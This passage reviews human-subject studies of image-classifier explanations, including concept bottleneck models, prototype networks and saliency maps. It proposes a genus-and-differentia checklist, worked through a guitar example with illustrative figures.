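Hill and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly students, colleagues, friends and relatives, to assess the sub-concepts that HiCEM discovered. The sub-concepts have no names, so a program used CLIP to pick the best-fitting of 20,000 common English words for each. Participants judged whether that word was an example of the parent concept, and whether pictures labelled with the sub-concept showed it.

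| | Yes | They are the same | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-concept is an example of its parent | 60.6% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 4.8% |
| Random word is an example of the parent | 3.8% | 0.2% | 91.3% | 4.7% |
| Labelled picture shows the sub-concept | 54.8% | – | 38.7% | 6.5% |
| Random picture shows the sub-concept | 0.9% | – | 97.9% | 1.2% |

Hill's group reports that people accepted 67.9% of the sub-concepts, compared with 4.0% of the random words. Both figures count the answer "they are the same" as acceptance. But if a sub-concept means the same as its parent, the method has not split anything, so 60.6%, which excludes that answer, is a better estimate of how often it found a narrower kind. People may have rejected some sub-concepts because of their one-word names rather than the sub-concepts themselves.

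Random controls are easy to beat because a word drawn from 20,000 is hardly ever an example of a vehicle, and a random ImageNet picture hardly ever shows a ship. Even if a sub-concept named "ships" actually responded to all vehicles, its pictures would still show ships more often than random pictures do. A harder control would use pictures of other vehicles, since a differentia of "ship" has to distinguish ships from them.

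People can also give a good explanation a lower rating because it is general. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 people saw a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. It explained each judgment with a set of similar picture snippets. In some sets, the people had the right position relative to the tracks but were doing various things. In others, they were all doing the same wrong thing. Participants rated the AI about equally in both cases, although only the varied actions suggested that it had generalised. They rated it higher when the snippets matched the picture exactly. They did notice when the position was wrong. A genus also leaves out details that vary among its members, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean that the model has the wrong genus.

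### Catching and correcting mistakes

A useful explanation should look less convincing when the model is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this for four older methods in 19 studies with 950 participants. In one task, people saw a picture of a bird, a predicted species with its name hidden, and an explanation. Depending on the method, they believed 66% to 76% of the correct predictions, but also 54% to 67% of the wrong ones.

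In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM heat maps, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about the same as guessing. When the model was wrong, they were better at identifying the species it had chosen, doing so 53.6% of the time. The heat maps therefore helped people identify the model's answer but did little to help them judge whether it was correct.

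ProtoTree, one of the four methods, explains its answer step by step, checking at each branch of a decision tree whether the picture contains something like a small patch from a training picture. When participants looked for the first step they disagreed with, they judged 52.8% of the predictions correctly, no better than chance. The patches were more likely the problem than the tree format, because participants had little trouble with a simple example of a decision tree, but people's ratings of how similar the patches were had almost no correlation with the network's (0.06).

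*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid how strongly each patch matched and did not follow the process part-prototype networks use. The tests may therefore have been somewhat unfair to the two methods that use patches.

Explanations with named features have done better in more recent work. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. Each participant made ten decisions, and the model was right about eight of them. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's answer, some also saw which of six concepts it had detected, and the rest could change those concepts and see how the answer changed.

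In the first study, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the model's answer alone, and 83% with the concepts, whether or not they could change them. The difference between 81% and 83% was not significant. The concepts were more useful when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who could see but not change the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer, though this difference was barely significant.

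The second study came close to testing distinguishing features, since people had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows by traits such as a striped chest or a white throat. Across the two studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks can work better than an unexplained answer, but only if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively change them. Such a system is a good fit for sibling species with visible differences, but probably a worse one for everyday objects that people already recognise.

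People may not make many corrections, however. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 skin specialists could correct a model's concepts while diagnosing pictures. Seven did, making 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's answer. In a second study, people played blackjack with a model's advice, and 23 of the 52 who could correct its concepts did so. The explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not make those decisions significantly more accurate. Closer agreement can do harm when the model is wrong, as the skin model was about three of the ten pictures.

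In about half of their changes, the specialists moved a score part of the way or changed the same score several times instead of clearly correcting it. This suggests that they were unsure or wanted to see how the answer depended on that score. Simulated users like those in Koh's tests never do this. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that even simulated corrections could make models less accurate when the list of concepts had been generated automatically.

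Users can also correct the model itself rather than a single answer. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to mark concepts the model should ignore. One test used a dataset in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. A bottleneck model with text concepts was right only 25.8% of the time on the group of pictures it handled worst.

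Deleting the marked concepts, such as "beach", reduced this to 13.9%. Standard retraining then raised it to 33.2%, but the model picked up new background concepts, including "bamboo". The researchers' method gives more weight to training pictures that break the link between bird and background, and blends unwanted backgrounds into the other pictures. It reached 51.9%, though results varied widely between sessions. People could identify reasons they would not accept, but the model needed the right kind of retraining before it stopped using them.

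### Why this group, why this class, why not another?

None of these studies separated reasons for the genus from reasons for the specific class. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation can be judged only against a particular question. They sort questions by whether they concern a broad group or a single class, and by whether they concern that category alone or in contrast with another.

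The usual question, "Why a sports car?", combines a question about the genus ("Why a car?") with one about the differentia ("Why a sports car and not another car?"), so a good answer could mention the wheels or the low roof. "Why a car and not a truck?" is about a differentia one level up, since cars and trucks are both vehicles.

The framework covers saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter most to an answer. Elisha's group hides the top 10% of those pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and combines the changes in the model's probabilities into one score. If p is a probability before hiding and p′ the probability afterwards, the scores at each step for a whole group and for a class against its siblings are:

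group score = average of (p − p′) over the classes in the group

class score = ½ × [(p − p′) for the class + average of (p′ − p) over its siblings]

Suppose a model gives "sports car" a probability of 0.80 and each of four other kinds of car 0.04. Hiding the low roof lowers "sports car" to 0.40 and raises the others to 0.12 each. The class score is ½ × (0.40 + 0.08) = 0.24, while the group score is only 0.016 because the model still assigns most of its probability to cars. A differentia should have this combination of a high class score and a low group score.

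But suppose that hiding the whole car lowers "sports car" to 0.05 and the others to 0.01. The group score rises to 0.174, as it should, but the class score also rises, to 0.36. A map that highlights the entire car can therefore score higher than one that highlights only the roof, even when the question is about distinguishing features.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines evidence from several layers of the network, did best in every test. Some of the same researchers developed that method.

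| Question | What it asks for | Best method | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a car? | genus | 46 | 43 |
| Why a car and not a truck? | differentia of the genus | 36 | 33 |
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | differentia against one sibling | 25 | 23 |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | differentia against all siblings | 5.4 | 4.5 |

Elisha and colleagues conclude that explaining a group is easier than explaining what sets a class apart from its siblings. This is plausible, since siblings share many features, but the scores are weak evidence for it because each question has its own formula. The groups also contain at least five classes, whose probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the group score as defined can't exceed 0.20. A score of 46 must therefore either not be a percentage or come from a different calculation. Comparing two methods on the same question is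 safer than comparing two questions.

The study also had no human raters. For a guitar, the heat maps for the genus ("strings") and the differentia ("six strings") could be identical, because both features occupy the same pixels. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) builds its contrasts from concepts instead, which could in principle distinguish the two.

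Explanations that contrast two categories have worked well for teaching. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), people learned to distinguish similar bird species better when they saw which region would have to change to turn one bird into the other. In *SCOUT* (2020), people practised with the regions that separated two species highlighted, then were tested on new pictures without highlights. They got 95% right, compared with 77% for people who had seen the whole picture highlighted and 60% for those who had seen random regions highlighted. In a similar test in *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), people who learned from contrasts between matching parts of the birds scored 82.1%, compared with 64.3% in the comparison condition.

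These results suggest that people can learn and use differentiae. They are weaker evidence that differentiae explain the model, because a field guide can also teach people to tell two birds apart without explaining any network. Researchers can test whether an explanation reveals how a model behaves by asking people to predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a suitable design, though for time series rather than photographs. Participants predict the AI's answer in 20 practice trials with feedback and then in 20 trials without it. Neither the HIL-CBM study nor the HiCEM study included such a task.

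### Scoring an explanation of "guitar"

Suppose a model labels a photograph "guitar" and gives three reasons: strings, a wooden body and six strings. Raters would probably call the explanation accurate because all three are true. But only "six strings" is a differentia, since "strings" supports only the genus, stringed instrument, and a wooden body is common among the guitar's siblings, including kotos and dulcimers.

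Some made-up percentages, including the earlier ones for six strings, show how much each reason helps once the genus is known:

| Reason | Guitars with the feature | Other stringed instruments with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Wooden body | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Six strings | 95% | 5% | 19 |

If the instrument is equally likely to be a guitar or something else with strings, the probability of a guitar is 50% after the first reason, 51% after the second and 95% after the third. (This assumes that the material of the body and the number of strings are unrelated.)

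A simple score is the share of reasons that are differentiae, here one in three. Leaving out the wooden body would raise it to one in two, which is right, because that reason added almost nothing. But leaving out "strings" as well would make the score perfect, even though the explanation would no longer give the genus. The genus therefore needs a separate mark. "A stringed instrument with six strings" would get full marks for both.

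The score also depends on the alternatives: against a six-string viola da gamba, the third ratio would fall to about 1.

### A checklist

The studies above each test a different part of what a good explanation needs. Combining them gives five checks, which none of the studies applied together:

| Check | How to test it | The guitar explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The genus is right | Ask people whether the object is a stringed instrument | Passes |
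| The feature is visible in the picture | Ask people who haven't seen the explanation to count the strings | Passes if all the strings are in view |
| Sibling classes lack the feature | Look for it in pictures of kotos and dulcimers | Only "six strings" passes |
| The answer changes when the feature changes | Edit the picture so that the instrument has four strings | Unknown without the test |
| People can apply the feature to new pictures | Teach them with the explanation, then test them without it | Should pass, unless a viola da gamba turns up |

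The HiCEM study came close to the first two checks. HIL-CBM's raters may have considered whether the features were visible, but that study did not measure this separately.

A network that relied on stage lighting but listed "six strings" would pass every check except the fourth. If it listed the lighting instead, it would pass the fourth check but fail the third, because people also play kotos on stage.

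The fourth check is the hardest to do well. *HOLMES* (Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) covered up named parts of animals, tools and vehicles, and found that removing a single part roughly halved the classifier's confidence. This shows that the region mattered, but not why. When its source lists no parts for a class, the method uses the parts of a more general class in WordNet, so it may explain a seagull by the parts of a bird. Covering the head then hides both the presence of a head, which all birds share, and the shape of the beak, which may distinguish a seagull from other birds.

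Changing a distinguishing feature is more informative than covering it. If a network recognises a guitar by genus (stringed instrument) and differentia (six strings), reducing the strings to four should lower its probability for "guitar" but leave its probability for "stringed instrument" about the same. Removing all the strings should lower both.
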